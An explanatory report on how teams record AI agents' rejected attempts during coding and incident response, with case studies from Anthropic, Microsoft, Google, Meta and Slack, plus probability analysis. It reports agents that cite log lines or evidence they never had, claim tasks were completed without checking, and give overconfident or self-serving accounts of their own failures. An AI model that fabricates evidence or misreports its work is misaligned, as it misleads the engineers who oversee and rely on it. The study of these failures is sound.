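# Recording AI Agents' Rejected Attempts: What Failed Hypotheses and Fabricated Causes Can Teach

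## What a rejected attempt is and where its record can go

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that works through a task by taking actions with tools and reading the results. Software teams use agents to write code, run tests and work out why a running system has broken, usually with a person reviewing some of the output. A rejected attempt is an output or action that a person turns down, that fails a test or that the environment blocks. Teams can discard these attempts or keep a record of them. Whether the record improves later work depends partly on what exactly was rejected and where the record goes.

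### How an agent works

A language model on its own can only produce text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into commands, runs them and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats an agent under test as the model and the harness working together.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a four-turn run that starts with a request to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model asks to run the test suite, and the harness returns three failures. The model then reads the source file and the test file. In the third turn, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. In the fourth, it briefly reports the fix, and the loop ends because the report contains no command.

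*BACAM* (2026), a paper on merging trained agents, writes the loop in compact notation. At step i the model has the history hᵢ = (o₀, r₀, a₀, …, oᵢ), where o stands for an observation, r for a passage of reasoning and a for an action. It produces rᵢ with a probability that depends on hᵢ, then aᵢ with a probability that depends on hᵢ and rᵢ, and the environment returns the next observation, oᵢ₊₁. The trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the full record of one run, from o₀ to the last observation. Since the history contains the model's own earlier reasoning, a false statement at step 3 is part of the input at every later step. A wrong action does further damage because it changes what the agent observes next.

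A trajectory can be complete and still contain false statements, because only the observations come from outside the model. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its transcript by stating that the flight is booked, when the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

A model's context is the limited amount of text it can see when it chooses its next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that messages, file contents and command output accumulate in the context until the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A new session starts without the previous conversation.

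### Where a person enters the loop

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets developers pause an agent before chosen actions and give a reviewer four options. Approving runs the action as proposed. Editing changes its details first, such as the recipient of an email. Rejecting skips the action and returns the reviewer's feedback to the agent. Responding answers a question the agent has asked the reviewer. LangChain warns against using a response to refuse an action, because the model receives the reply as the result of a successful action.

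Claude Code handles a refusal much as LangChain does. After a denial, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries something else or reports that it cannot continue. The person can also stop the agent mid-action, or type a correction that the model reads once the running commands finish.

A person does not see every action, though. Recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. Microsoft sells an agent for incident response, which means restoring a failed service, and by default it does this work without waiting for approval. With these settings, the person mostly sees finished work and finished explanations.

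Researchers who study recorded sessions have had to decide which messages count as refusals. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of coding agents, distinguishes four reactions: correcting the agent, rejecting what it did or proposed, interrupting it, and redirecting it to another approach because of what it did. It does not count giving the next step after finished work or supplying information that the agent could not have had. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts messages into corrections, rejections and failure reports, with interruptions as a separate group, and finds at least one of these in about half of all turns.

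A rejection is a refusal, and it may come without a reason. For example, a person who clicks "Deny" stops one action without saying whether it was mistaken, badly timed or just unwanted. In a correction, a person says what was wrong or what to do instead.

### A constructed example: the connection pool

In an invented example, a shop's online ordering service starts returning errors. An agent investigates and names an exhausted database connection pool as the cause. According to the agent, the service has a limited set of open database connections, and new requests fail because all of them are in use. As evidence, it quotes a log line about a timeout while waiting for a free connection. It proposes to raise the connection limit and restart the service.

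The engineer on duty searches the logs and finds no such line, so she rejects the proposal and keeps looking. The cause turns out to be an expired certificate, the digital document the service uses to prove its identity to the database. She renews it and the errors stop. Then she tells the agent that the log line does not exist and that the certificate had expired.

The agent's explanation sounded right because either fault would cut the service off from its database. But the line it quoted appears only in its reasoning and in none of the trajectory's observations, so a text search is enough to expose the fabrication. That check requires the observations, so a summary that kept the conclusion but dropped the command output would make it impossible.

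Under the rules of *SWE-WhatIf*, the statement in her message about the log line is a correction, but the one about the certificate might not be pushback at all if the agent had no way to read the expiry date.

### What exactly the person refused

Small changes to the example separate four things that the word "failure" tends to cover.

Suppose the agent had first tried to open the log under the wrong file name, received an error, and then tried another name. The first attempt would be a failed action. *CLEANER* (2026), a paper on training agents that write code, marks each observation with a plus or minus sign according to whether the code ran or broke. This signal takes no extra work to collect, but it doesn't show whether the idea behind the command was sensible. In the connection-pool case, the restart might have run without error even if the idea behind it was wrong.

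A failed hypothesis is a proposed cause that could be checked and turned out to be false. If the agent had suggested pool exhaustion as a possible cause, then counted the connections and found twelve of a hundred in use, it would have been working properly and produced a failed hypothesis. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in the company's handbook for engineers who keep services running, describes diagnosis as proposing causes and ruling them out. An engineer who suspects that a database is refusing connections can test the idea by logging in with the service's credentials, and a successful login refutes it. Google advises engineers to note each idea, test and result so that nobody has to repeat the steps.

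Microsoft's incident agent keeps notes of this kind by itself. In a sample investigation from Microsoft, also of an order service returning errors, the agent first considers a recent deployment. It marks this hypothesis invalidated because the last deployment was three days ago and the errors began half an hour ago. It then finds the database close to its capacity limit and marks that hypothesis validated. The agent can also mark a hypothesis inconclusive when the evidence can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

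A fabricated cause rests on evidence the agent never had. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied language models doing root cause analysis, which means working back from a fault's symptoms to its cause. They read samples of the models' diagnoses over several rounds and listed 16 reasoning failures. The first is fabricated evidence, in which the model cites alerts, metrics, logs or traces that are absent from the material it received. The list has separate entries for unsupported causal links, evidence too weak to support the diagnosis, and assumed tool results treated as real.

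Under this definition, a fabricated cause can be true. If the pool had been exhausted, the agent would have been right by luck, but the log line would still not exist. The term also doesn't imply lying. A confident, plausible but unsupported explanation given without intent to deceive is usually called confabulation. The distinction matters for record-keeping because an honest failed hypothesis leaves a true observation that a later agent can use, such as twelve connections of a hundred, while a fabricated cause leaves a false one.

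Sometimes the person refuses a correct proposal. The engineer might have turned down a new certificate because a colleague was already installing one. Evidence that this is common comes from pull requests, proposed changes to a project's code that its maintainers either merge or close. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests by coding agents, all from well-known open-source projects and with some human comment. They found clear technical failures, such as failing tests, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, for example because a newer change had replaced them. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

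The unexplained closures limit what anyone can conclude, because if all of them were due to technical failures, the share of real failures would rise to about 69%. The share of clear failures also varied by agent. Of the two agents with the most rejected pull requests in the sample, Devin had a share of 24.2% and OpenAI Codex had 47.8%. Peralta and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the projects in which each agent works.

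*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 600 rejected pull requests, the largest group of which no person ever reviewed. Of the 600, 142 duplicated existing work, and 19 were technically incorrect or solved the wrong problem. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a technically correct change that maintainers closed because it did not address the bottlenecks that mattered.

Storing every rejected attempt as an example of error will therefore mislabel some good work. Microsoft's *Build active learning from human feedback*, a tutorial built around a fictional retailer, includes sample code that keeps rejections with a stated reason and labels them all "incorrect". But one reason a reviewer can choose is that the proposal was outside the agent's authority, and a refund can be correct even if the agent had no authority to propose it.

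### Four places for the record

The engineer's rejection message first enters the agent's current context, where it stays and can influence every remaining step of that run. It reaches a later run only if someone resumes the session, which restores the earlier conversation.

External memory is stored text from earlier runs that the harness can put into the context of later ones. It may hold whole trajectories, but more often it holds lessons, which are short rules or explanations inferred from a trajectory. One trajectory can support many lessons. From the connection-pool case, someone could write "check certificate dates when a service cannot reach its database", "quote a log line only after finding it", or "the connection pool is not the cause of these errors". The third was true that morning but is false as a general rule. When a lesson appears in a later run's context, the model may or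 may not follow it.

Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) extract lessons of this kind automatically in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*. In their example of an agent shopping online, a checkout that failed because it lacked a payment method, and then succeeded, yields a tip on recovery. A run that emptied the cart one item at a time yields a tip on efficiency, and a clean run yields a tip on strategy. Finding the right lesson is hard because a run that fails at step 15 may have gone wrong at step 3. Each tip links to the run it came from, so people can later find out why the system gave it.

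Claude Code also takes notes. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the agent saves a person's corrections as "feedback" notes and skips what it could work out from the code, including debugging fixes. By that rule, it would probably save the engineer's remark about invented log lines and leave out the certificate. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever comes first. Anthropic says the model reads the notes as context but is not guaranteed to follow them. The harness deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so a note can remain after the transcript that supports it is gone.

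Weights are the numbers inside a model that training changes. Training on the rejected diagnosis would make similar diagnoses more or less likely in every later run, but would leave no note in the context that a person could read or delete. Fang and colleagues prefer written memory partly for that reason. They object that reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights according to a reward, needs a lot of data, is expensive to repeat and gives little insight into why behaviour changed.

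The record can also become a test case, a task with a fixed starting point and a rule for judging the result. A test case doesn't change the agent, but it shows people whether the old mistake has come back before they release a new model or new instructions. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. The connection-pool example therefore needs at least two tests, one with an expired certificate and one with an exhausted pool. With only the first, an agent that never blamed the pool would pass. A grader should also check that every log line the agent quotes exists.

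### Three questions for the evidence

Google argues that failures can teach human engineers things that successes do not, and gives the example of a web server that could handle only about 800 of the 8,000 connections a team needed. Once the team records that result, the next team can rule the server out without repeating the test. But that result was a measurement. It is less obvious what the rejected diagnosis adds in the connection-pool case, where a record of the successful repair would be enough to send a later agent to the certificate.

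A model often writes the lesson from its own failed attempt, and its account may be unreliable. An agent that invented a log line to explain an outage could just as easily give a false reason for inventing it. When no outside verdict on whether a run succeeded is available, the system that Fang and colleagues built infers the outcome from the agent's own reflections.

A correction may not last. Microsoft quotes its own engineers as saying that once they have taught their incident agent and had it update its memory, "it doesn't fail that class of problem again", but the company is describing its own product and gives no measurements. A correction may be lost when the harness summarises the conversation, or the model may read it in a note and not follow it. A correction may also last too long. If the shop's connection pool does run out one day, an agent with a note that the pool is never to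 blame will look everywhere else first.

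## Reports from engineers who use agents in incident response

Several companies have published accounts of how their on-call engineers work with agents. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in March 2026, Alex Palcuie of Anthropic's reliability team described using Claude, the company's language model, to keep Claude itself running. Since about January 2026, he has asked Claude about an incident before opening his monitoring dashboards. He says it cannot yet replace the engineer on call. In his experience, it gathers evidence far faster than any person but is unreliable at working out what the evidence means.

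### Fraud behind the server errors

On New Year's Eve 2025, some requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began failing with internal server errors. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate, and gave it instruction files that explain how a request travels through Anthropic's systems and where the company keeps its data. Claude queried the error records and traced the failures to image-processing code that had been live for weeks without trouble. It then read some of the failing requests and found exactly 22 images in each.

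About 200 accounts were sending requests with 22 images, and all had started at roughly the same time that night. They belonged to a group of about 4,000 accounts that someone had created from one email template, at nine sign-ups a minute. The other 3,800 had been unused since 28 December. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud.

Palcuie says he would have reported a bug to the team that owned the code and would not have called in the account-abuse team that night. The bug was real, so his report would have been correct but incomplete, and the accounts would have stayed. Claude got further by running one more query each time, all of which another engineer could have rerun.

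### A lost cache that looks like a shortage of servers

Palcuie's example of failure is a recurring fault in the servers that run Claude. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For every token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which stay the same afterwards, so servers can store them in a "KV cache". Without the cache, a server would have to process the whole text again for each new token. Writing 1,000 tokens would take about 500,000 token computations instead of 1,000, not counting the user's prompt.

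With the cache, a server first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, which needs a lot of computing power. It then generates tokens one by one, reusing the stored keys and values. The cache can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. When servers lose it, they must repeat prefill for many prompts at once, and Anthropic has not set aside the computing power for that.

On Palcuie's graph of such an incident, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Whenever he asked Claude what had happened, it answered that request volume had increased and that the service needed more servers. But the extra requests came from the servers repeating lost work, so they were a result of the fault, a broken cache. More servers might absorb some of the repeated work, but they would not fix the cache. A rush of new users that overloaded the servers would produce the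 same graph. A count of active users could show which explanation is right, and so could the share of tokens that the servers read from the cache.

Claude's answer was a failed hypothesis rather than a fabricated cause, because the graph was real but the causal link was wrong. A rule that agents quote only existing evidence would not have caught the mistake.

Palcuie corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He says that a correction in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of a session, makes it understand this situation, but that it will still confuse correlation with causation "in the other 99 situations". His account shows what the error looks like and that it came back after correction, but learning how common it is would require testing the agent on many incidents with known causes.

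Palcuie also warns that a new colleague would immediately believe the capacity explanation. He resists it because he has seen this outage too many times, and he admits that engineers make the same kind of mistake when they see two lines and blame the latest release. If an inexperienced reviewer approved the capacity explanation, a record of rejected attempts might then contain a false cause that a person had confirmed.

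*The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026), written under a Microsoft engineer's user name, describes how Microsoft's incident agent solved a similar problem. An alert reported that the share of tokens coming from the cache was falling. The agent found that Claude Haiku had no cache hits, but only because its requests averaged about 180 tokens, below the 4,096-token minimum for caching. For Claude Opus, the hit rate had really dropped, from about 70% to 48% in a week. The agent compared the drop with the release history and traced it to a single code change that had reordered the prompts. The prompts no longer began with the same text, so the servers could not reuse stored work.

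This agent had an easier start than Palcuie's because the alert already named the cache, whereas Palcuie's graph showed only requests and errors. The agent could also read the code change that had caused the drop.

The Microsoft engineers claim that their agent never repeats a class of failure once taught, but they do not define "class". The claim is compatible with Palcuie's experience if a class is as narrow as one kind of graph, while the two accounts conflict if it includes every case in which two lines rise together.

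### Anthropic's file of lessons

Another team at Anthropic has its agent keep notes on every incident. In *Claude on call*, the engineer Sachin Malhotra describes this agent, which responds first when something breaks in continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of code changes. One evening, a colleague reported that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. The agent found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning, and judged it safe to switch the feature off. The colleague did so, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

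The notes are in a file called lessons.md. For each resolved incident, the agent automatically adds what happened, the root cause, the fix and the "gotcha", or trap to remember. It reads the file at the start of every new investigation so that its first hypothesis takes recent incidents into account. When a pattern shows up often enough, the team adds it to the agent's investigation instructions. The instructions for one kind of bug are 617 lines long. Malhotra produced them by working through an incident with Claude step by step, then having Claude write down the steps.

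His favourite entry is about his own mistake. He had assumed something from a configuration file before checking any measurements, and the agent wrote, "Config tells you what could go wrong; metrics tell you what did." The lesson comes from a person's failed reasoning, and it would be useful in many other incidents.

However, none of the four fields that Malhotra names is for hypotheses an investigation ruled out. An entry for the shop's connection-pool incident would give the order errors, the expired certificate and its renewal. It would mention the exhausted pool or the invented log line only if the agent happened to pick it as the gotcha. A later agent would still find the certificate sooner, but nobody could use the file to see how often the agent had wrongly blamed the pool.

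An automatic entry can also be wrong. Palcuie has Claude draft the reports that engineers write after an incident, using the team's chat messages and meeting transcripts. The drafts are readable and about 80% of the way to a finished report, but the causes are their weakest part. Claude settles on one explanation too quickly and lacks the system's history, such as why the team never tested its backup database. Palcuie asks colleagues to review a draft before sharing it, because he has seen unreviewed reports spread and replace the true account. His team tells Claude to insert a to-do for a person wherever it is unsure, and the report stays unofficial until someone has resolved every to-do. Malhotra describes no such review for lessons.md, which the agent reads before every investigation.

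### Records that include what failed

Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, part of the manual for its incident agent, describes how the agent records failures. Thirty minutes after a conversation goes quiet, the agent writes a summary of the symptoms, the root cause, the steps that worked and the "pitfalls to avoid", which cover dead ends and steps that did not help. One sample pitfall is that restarting a service made no difference. The agent also saves notes on failed strategies. In Microsoft's example, raising a memory limit did not help because the real problem was a limit on processor time. That note is more useful than "did not help" alone because it gives both the refuted idea and the one that replaced it. Each summary links to the original conversation, so a person can check it.

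Keeping such notes has also caused problems. In Microsoft's earlier system, sanchitmehta writes, the agent and the sessions it learned from were limited, so the knowledge it produced was limited too. The system also retrieved notes by embedding similarity, a numerical estimate of how close two texts are in meaning. This was a poor way to find notes that would help with a diagnosis, because "KV cache regression" and "prompt prefix instability" can describe the same chain of causes but may score as far apart. The team replaced it with plain text files that the agent opens and follows by itself. Old notes can still become misleading when a service changes, and two sessions can still write conflicting advice into the same file. The team has not solved these problems, and for now relies on dates and on marking entries as outdated.

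Slack records hypotheses while an investigation is still running. Its *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a team of agents that investigate security alerts. One agent directs the work and keeps a journal, labeling each entry as a decision, observation, finding, question, action or hypothesis. The other agents read the journal, and the director uses it to notice dead ends. Specialist agents gather evidence, and a critic agent can open the commands and results they cite before scoring each finding.

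Of 170,000 findings, the critic rated 15.4% "misguided", meaning that they had no evidence or misread it, and another 10.4% "speculative". Slack keeps a record of these weak findings in the critic's scored report but leaves them out of the timeline of events. The percentages are one model's ratings of other models' work, and Slack concedes that the critic can also be wrong. To limit its errors, Slack uses a stronger model for the critic, gives it narrow instructions, and drops any finding from the timeline that does not fit the rest of the evidence. This last check may not catch the kind of error in Palcuie's example, because a capacity shortage fits a graph of rising requests and errors.

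Google's system comes closest to a full record. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a rule that Google's agents must log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for an action and their confidence. Google stores the full trace of every run of its main incident agent. It also uses chat messages, notes and typed commands to reconstruct what human engineers did in an incident, including the hypotheses they considered. When an engineer declares an incident under control, the system suggests which actions fixed it, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion. Those answers become the reference data for testing agents. In one example, after an agent named the wrong cause, a second model compared the agent's work with the reference data, wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

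### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic reports that its on-call agent posts a first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, though Malhotra says the agent does not always get the cause right the first time. He does not compare the agent's performance with and without lessons.md. His article also promotes a product that Anthropic sells and comes with a kit for setting up a similar agent.

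*Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026) reports that Meta's first incident agent gave confident recommendations on incomplete evidence, and engineers learned to ignore it. Meta then required every conclusion to trace back to a specific query and its result. If the agent cannot cite a source, it gives no conclusion. Mitra says this one change made engineers much more willing to use the agent.

The rule should prevent invented log lines, but it does much less to prevent wrong causal links. In Mitra's sample incident, the agent blamed a configuration change with 85% confidence because errors rose five minutes after it. It had also checked for recent releases, feature switches and unhealthy machines and found nothing, so it had more evidence than timing alone, but the engineer still approved undoing the change based on a correlation.

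Meta's agent names the correct root cause with its first hypothesis about 40% of the time, and its top hypothesis matches a senior engineer's about 80% of the time. If both figures covered the same incidents and hypotheses, the engineers could have been right in at most 60% of cases, made up of the 40% in which the agent was right and the 20% in which they disagreed with it. Agreement with an expert would then be a poor substitute for knowing the actual cause.

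At Meta, an engineer reviews each investigation and adds its lessons to the agent's procedures, such as checking configuration changes first for a certain service. The median time from detecting an incident to containing it fell from about 9.5 hours to 3.8 over a year. Mitra credits the whole system, including faster data gathering and better tools, so this figure doesn't measure how much the recorded lessons contributed. Microsoft's engineers judged that their agent addressed the actual root cause in 45% of new kinds of incident before a redesign and 75% after it, but the redesign gave the agent source code and operating guides along with its past notes, so the notes' contribution is also unclear.

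Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that, in a controlled comparison at Google, showing on-call engineers an AI-written hypothesis cut the mean time to contain an incident by 10%. This is better evidence that the hypotheses caused the improvement than a before-and-after figure would be. However, the experiment tested the value of a hypothesis during the incident, and did not compare agents with and without a record of earlier mistakes.

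### The dispute over single root causes

Most of these records have a field for "the root cause", but many accident specialists object to the idea of a single root cause. Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause, because a visible failure requires several faults at once. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies the argument to software and attributes the search for one cause to engineers' habit of explaining a system by its parts. Palcuie also thinks the cause was never just the release or the code change, and that the explanation should include the processes that let it through.

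*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) gives the example of Google Maps showing names such as "Indianapolis city (balance)", which were copied from a US census dataset. An ordinary root cause analysis found that the checking tool could not detect wrong names and that the import policy did not say which states to sample. Barroso objects that such an analysis treats the order of events as a chain of causes. It assumes the dataset would have failed review if the reviewers had looked at the right states, but managers could still have overridden them. Analysts also tend to choose events that are familiar, simple or convenient to blame.

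Barroso prefers a method called CAST, in which investigators ask why each group's behaviour made sense to it at the time. The import team had trusted its policy because the errors in earlier datasets were evenly spread. The engineers were slow to remove the data because they did not think they needed to.

On this view, the rejected diagnosis in Palcuie's cache case was partly right. With enough spare servers, Anthropic could have redone the lost work without errors, so the lack of capacity was one of the conditions for the outage. Claude was wrong that demand had grown. A later agent would learn to ignore capacity if the whole answer were labeled "incorrect", and would buy servers without fixing the cache if it were labeled "correct". A more accurate record would label each claim separately and include the observation that confirmed or refuted it, such as a count of active users.

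Google avoids part of the dispute over single root causes by also scoring the repair. It counts a proposed action as correct only if it exactly matches the reference, including the program and version to roll back. Engineers can agree on the correct action more easily than on a cause, although an agent with a mistaken explanation may still propose the right rollback. Fabricated evidence is inexcusable even when an outage has several contributing causes, because a log line that the agent invented can't support any of them.

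## What a rejection can teach in principle

The companies' figures don't separately measure what a rejected diagnosis adds to a later investigation, but probability theory can give an answer in a simple case. Suppose that in the shop's outage, the agent blames the connection pool and the engineer clicks "Reject" without giving a reason.

### How far one rejection should move the agent

Suppose the outage has only one cause and that, judging by past outages, it is an exhausted pool with probability 0.4, a bad deployment with probability 0.3, an expired certificate with probability 0.2 or a full disk with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the engineer rejects a false cause with probability 0.9 and a true one with probability 0.1.

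Bayes' rule multiplies each cause's starting probability by the chance of a rejection if that cause were the true one, then divides by the sum of these products. The products are 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the pool, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the deployment, 0.18 for the certificate and 0.09 for the disk. They add up to 0.58, so the pool's probability falls to 0.04 / 0.58, or about 0.07, and the others rise to about 0.47, 0.31 and 0.16.

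The rejection makes the pool much less likely but leaves the other three causes in the same ratio of 3 to 2 to 1. An agent that followed these numbers would check the deployment next, although the certificate was the actual cause. If the engineer independently rejected the deployment too, the certificate would become the most likely cause, at 0.53.

A less reliable reviewer weakens the update:

| Cause | Before | After rejection by a reviewer who is right 90% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
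|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted pool | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Bad deployment | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Expired certificate | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Full disk | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

A reviewer can also be unreliable in this sense without making mistakes, because she may reject a correct diagnosis for workflow reasons. If the engineer rejected true causes half the time for such reasons, and false ones 90% of the time as before, the pool's probability would fall only to 0.27.

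### What a bare rejection leaves out

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit, and it carries less if one answer was more likely from the start or if the reviewer sometimes errs. In the example, the uncertainty about the four causes is about 1.8 bits. The engineer's verdict removes about 0.5 bits on average, and the verdict of a reviewer who is right 70% of the time removes only about 0.1.

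Finding the mistake in a long run takes much more information than learning that the run failed. If one of 15 steps is faulty and all are equally likely, locating it takes log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. The label "failed" doesn't help find it, because the label would be the same whichever step was at fault. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on training models with written feedback, notes more generally that quite different errors can receive the same score, so the score doesn't show where or why the reasoning went wrong. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out that a written comment can locate an error, identify the rule it broke or suggest a repair.

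*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much such comments can help. In its example, a learner has to find a hidden sequence of L correct reasoning steps, with S options at each step. Its measure of difficulty is roughly the number of attempts that can still be informative after feedback on all the earlier ones. If the learner is told only whether the whole sequence is right, the difficulty can grow as fast as S to the power L, because it may have to try every sequence. If it is also told which step was the first wrong one, it can work out one step at a time, and the bound drops to S × L. If the feedback corrects that step, the bound is L, and if it gives the full answer, one attempt is enough. With five steps and ten options at each, and ignoring constant factors, the bounds are 100,000, 50, 5 and 1. The largest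 reduction comes from learning where the first mistake is.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing among N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is three bits for eight training runs, but adds that one bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one. If an agent proposed a repair that would delete the shop's orders, rejecting it without explanation would be enough to save them. But anyone who writes a lesson from the rejection alone has to guess which step was wrong and why, and experiments on agents' memory show that vague feedback does produce false lessons.

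The trajectory can supply some information the label lacks. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models find the decisive error in a failed run, meaning the earliest wrong step whose correction would have led to success. In one run, an agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked a film in that table, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. Someone who saw only the final answer might blame step 19.

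When models received the whole log of a failed run in one prompt, they identified the exact step where the error occurred in 15% to 18% of 184 runs. Deng and colleagues' method, which first maps which steps used which earlier results, reached 52.7% with the best of three models. It reached 80.3% on 300 runs from a collection with deliberately planted errors, but the best model identified the type of error correctly in only 41% of cases. So even with the full log, a lesson may describe the wrong mistake. Accurate diagnosis appears to matter, since accuracy on new tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points when the team gave its diagnoses to a system that writes reusable instructions from past runs, compared with the system's usual procedure.

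A collection of failed runs can help locate a mistake even if nobody has marked the faulty steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that most steps in a failed run are ordinary. Its method uses a language model to turn each step into a list of numbers, then gives high scores to steps that fit the common patterns poorly. The highest score may go to a consequence of the mistake, such as the last of several failed retries after a wrong command, so the method adds part of each step's score to the scores of the earlier steps which that step draws on.

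With a small model, the method found the exact step in 23% to 62% of cases across five test sets, more than any other method the team ran on the same model. But the team needed some runs with marked steps to choose the method's settings. The method also needs the trajectories, so anyone who stored only the verdicts could not use it.

### Lessons about the system and lessons about the agent

A failed hypothesis can teach an engineer something about the system. Google describes a customer's app that had become almost ten times slower. A developer noticed that one kind of database call had increased along with the delay, and suspected that the database lacked an index it needed to find records quickly. But the engineers then saw that images, which the app did not load from that database, had also slowed down. This refuted the hypothesis, so they looked elsewhere and found a delay of about 250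 milliseconds before the app called any other service. The app was working through thousands of unnecessary access-control entries on every request. A security scan had triggered a bug that created them.

If the engineer rejects the diagnosis because the log line the agent invented is missing, she has not tested whether the pool was exhausted, and the probability of that cause should stay near 0.4. The fall to 0.07 applies only if her verdict depends on whether the cause is true. But if an exhausted pool normally writes such a line to the log, its absence is evidence against that cause, so the record should include the search result.

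The fabrication shows that this agent, with this model and these instructions, sometimes quotes evidence it never had. That is useful beyond the order service, because the same agent may do it when it investigates payments or deliveries. By contrast, a count of twelve connections in use out of a hundred describes one service at one moment, whichever agent made the count. An entry that reads "pool exhaustion: rejected" could describe either case, so readers can't tell which one occurred.

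### What the accepted diagnoses hide

A team that wants to know how often its agent invents evidence needs a record of the rejected diagnoses. Suppose the agent produces 20 diagnoses, of which engineers accept 12 and reject 8. If one accepted diagnosis and five rejected ones cite evidence that does not exist, the rate of invented evidence is 8% (1 in 12) among the accepted diagnoses but 30% (6 in 20) across all of them.

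Better reviewing makes this bias worse. If the engineers had also caught the one fabrication they accepted, the remaining 11 accepted diagnoses would include no fabrications, while the agent's real rate would still be 30%. Keeping only the original eight rejections would overstate the rate, because five of them (63%) were fabrications.

A colleague deciding how far to trust a diagnosis that has passed review can use the 8%, but a manager thinking of dropping the review needs the 30%. Calculating either figure requires someone to check the evidence in accepted diagnoses as carefully as in rejected ones. The 30% also comes from only twenty cases. If they were a random sample, the agent's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 12% and 54%.

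Engineers' documents can also leave out failures. Google advises its staff to distrust any design document or performance review that mentions no failures, because either someone has filtered it too heavily or its author was not rigorous.

### The precedent of failed chemical syntheses

Chemists faced this problem before AI agents existed. Journals mostly publish reactions that worked, and the failures stay in laboratory notebooks. In Haverford College's account, the chemist Alexander Norquist says that a paper on five compounds would describe five reactions, even though the researchers might have run a hundred.

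Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues (2016), including Norquist, used the notebooks in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*. They collected nearly 4,000 reactions, many of them failures, from a decade of work in Norquist's laboratory, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. The reactions were meant to grow crystals of vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic ingredient. The team described each reaction by nearly 300 properties and trained a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between classes of examples, to predict which conditions would work.

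They then tried new combinations of ingredients in the laboratory. The conditions the model recommended produced crystals in 89% of cases, against 78% for those the chemists chose. According to ChemistryViews, the model's success did not depend on how closely the new organic ingredients resembled the known ones. The team also turned the model into a decision tree, a readable chart of successive choices, and drew three new chemical hypotheses from it.

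The study compared a model with chemists, so it does not measure how much the failures contributed. A direct test would have compared the model with one trained only on the successes. *Rolling the dice again*, the team's later look back at the work, does give a good reason for including failures: a model trained on reactions that nearly all succeed cannot predict which conditions will fail.

Three members of the team later found a weakness in such records. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) examined notebooks on a related family of compounds and found that the chemists had run almost all their reactions at the same acidity, following an earlier publication. They then ran reactions under randomly chosen conditions, and trained one model on 370 of these and another on 467 successful and failed reactions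 that people had chosen. On 110 new reactions, the model trained on random choices was right 79% of the time and the other 69%.

The two models disagreed on 23 of the new reactions. Each time, the model trained on human choices predicted failure and the other predicted success, and the reaction succeeded in 16 cases. The test may have favored the random data somewhat, because Jia and colleagues had also chosen the conditions of the 110 test reactions at random. Still, the result shows that keeping every failure does not make a record complete. A full log of an agent's diagnoses contains only the causes the agent thought of, so if the agent blames the connection pool every time, the log will contain little about certificates.

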